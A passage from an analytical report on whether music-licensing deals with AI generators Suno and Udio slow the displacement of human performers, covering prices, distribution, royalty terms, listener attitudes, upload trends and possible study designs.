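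Each deal is also evidence that a market for training licences exists, which could make unlicensed training riskier for other AI companies. That would require courts to count lost licence fees as harm, which the judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases refused to do.

#### Price

Sharing revenue with Warner must cost Suno much more than the $2,000 it had spent on training data, but Suno has not raised its subscription prices. It has limited downloads, however, which raises the cost of mass uploads to at least 40 cents a song for Premier subscribers.

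Licence fees make almost no difference to someone deciding whether to hire a performer. The union minimum of $316 for a session singer is about 790 times the price of a generated song. Even if licence fees raised that price to $10, the song would still be far cheaper than a singer. A licence could bring performers more money, but it is unlikely to make them competitive on price.

#### Distribution

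Udio is the clearest evidence that a licence can slow replacement, because its settlement with Universal ended downloads. Some users presumably moved to Suno, so the amount of generated music in circulation fell by less than Udio's share.

The evidence on Suno is mixed. Its download limits still allow mass exports, and its deal with Believe, which had earlier blocked Suno's music, may have made distribution easier. It is unclear how far Believe has relaxed that block.

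Universal and Warner have also negotiated contracts that keep some AI-generated tracks out of the royalty pools their artists share. These contracts should reduce the dilution of those artists' royalties, but a label can ask a streaming service for such terms without licensing music to an AI company. Grainge traces Universal's terms to an initiative that began three years before his memo. Complete Music Update notes that such terms could shift more of the dilution onto independent artists.

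The major labels could harm featured artists more by marketing AI-generated acts than by licensing recordings for training. *AI Musicians vs. Machines* (2026), an article by the consultancy OC&C, estimates that about 0.2 percent of tracks receive 60 to 80 percent of all streams, and argues that hits depend on promotion, playlists and live shows as well as on the song. So far, the majors have not put that effort into AI-generated acts.

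#### Public acceptance

Little evidence suggests that the deals have made listeners more open to AI music. Luminate found that Americans' interest in it fell between May and November 2025, just as the majors were signing their first licences with Suno and Udio. Most listeners probably didn't know about the deals. OC&C reports that nearly half of consumers feel uncomfortable with fully AI-generated songs, although around two thirds are open to hearing them. These results don't show whether people would feel differently about a song from a licensed model.

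### Why the rise in uploads doesn't settle it

The number of AI-generated tracks Deezer received each day rose from about 10,000 to 50,000 in the ten months to November 2025, then to about 90,000 by the following July. The licences that Universal and Warner signed shortly before or during the second period may not explain the later rise, because uploads were already growing at a similar pace. Daily uploads increased by an average of about 4,000 a month in the first period and 5,000 a month in the second, and growth slowed in percentage terms.

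The licensed models also arrived too late to explain the rise in uploads. Suno did not release v6 until September 2026, and Udio's settlement stopped downloads from its site. If the deals increased uploads before v6, they must have done so indirectly, for example by helping Suno raise money or attract users to its older models.

The number of AI-generated tracks reaching Deezer hardly changed between July and October 2026, when Suno introduced both v6 and its download limits. This is weak evidence that licences slow the growth of AI-generated music. Deezer had announced in July that it would remove tracks used for fraud, which may have discouraged some uploaders, and growth might have levelled off anyway.

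### A comparison that could show the effect

Deezer says it can identify which model made a track, so it could compare Suno's tracks with those from other generators before and after the download limits. Even this comparison could mislead, as the invented figures below show.

| AI-generated tracks per day | Before the limits | After the limits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Suno | 50,000 | 40,000 | −10,000 |
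| From other generators | 20,000 | 30,000 | +10,000 |
| Total | 70,000 | 70,000 | 0 |

If researchers used the other generators to estimate what would have happened to Suno without the limits, they would conclude that the limits had removed 20,000 tracks a day. In fact, 10,000 tracks would have moved from one generator to another, and performers would face as much competition as before. Kyncl warns about this outcome, which researchers can detect only by also counting the total number of tracks.

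A comparison between countries would avoid some of this problem, because people can't easily switch to a service that has launched only in another country. If Spotify introduced its licensed remix tool in ten countries six months before offering it in ten similar ones, researchers could compare how listening to human-performed recordings changed in the two groups. Ideally Spotify would choose the order at random, because the countries where it expected AI remixes to be popular might also be those where listening habits were already changing.

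Udio could run a similar test with 200 artists who have agreed to take part in its app. It could add a randomly chosen half of them first, then see whether their ordinary recordings gain or lose streams relative to the rest. Comparing artists who agree with those who refuse would be unfair, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. The test would show whether fan-made versions replace the originals or advertise them. It would reveal little about session musicians, whose work would have to be measured by bookings.

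Researchers could compare bookings across types of client. If film companies have been waiting for a licensed generator, union session work for films should fall faster after one becomes available than work for clients who were already using unlicensed tools. The musicians' union could help by publishing monthly session counts by type of client, though these would miss non-union work.

All these comparisons would miss effects that reach everyone at once. If Warner's licence helped Suno raise money and build a better model, musicians in every country would face that model at the same time, so there would be no unaffected group to compare them with.
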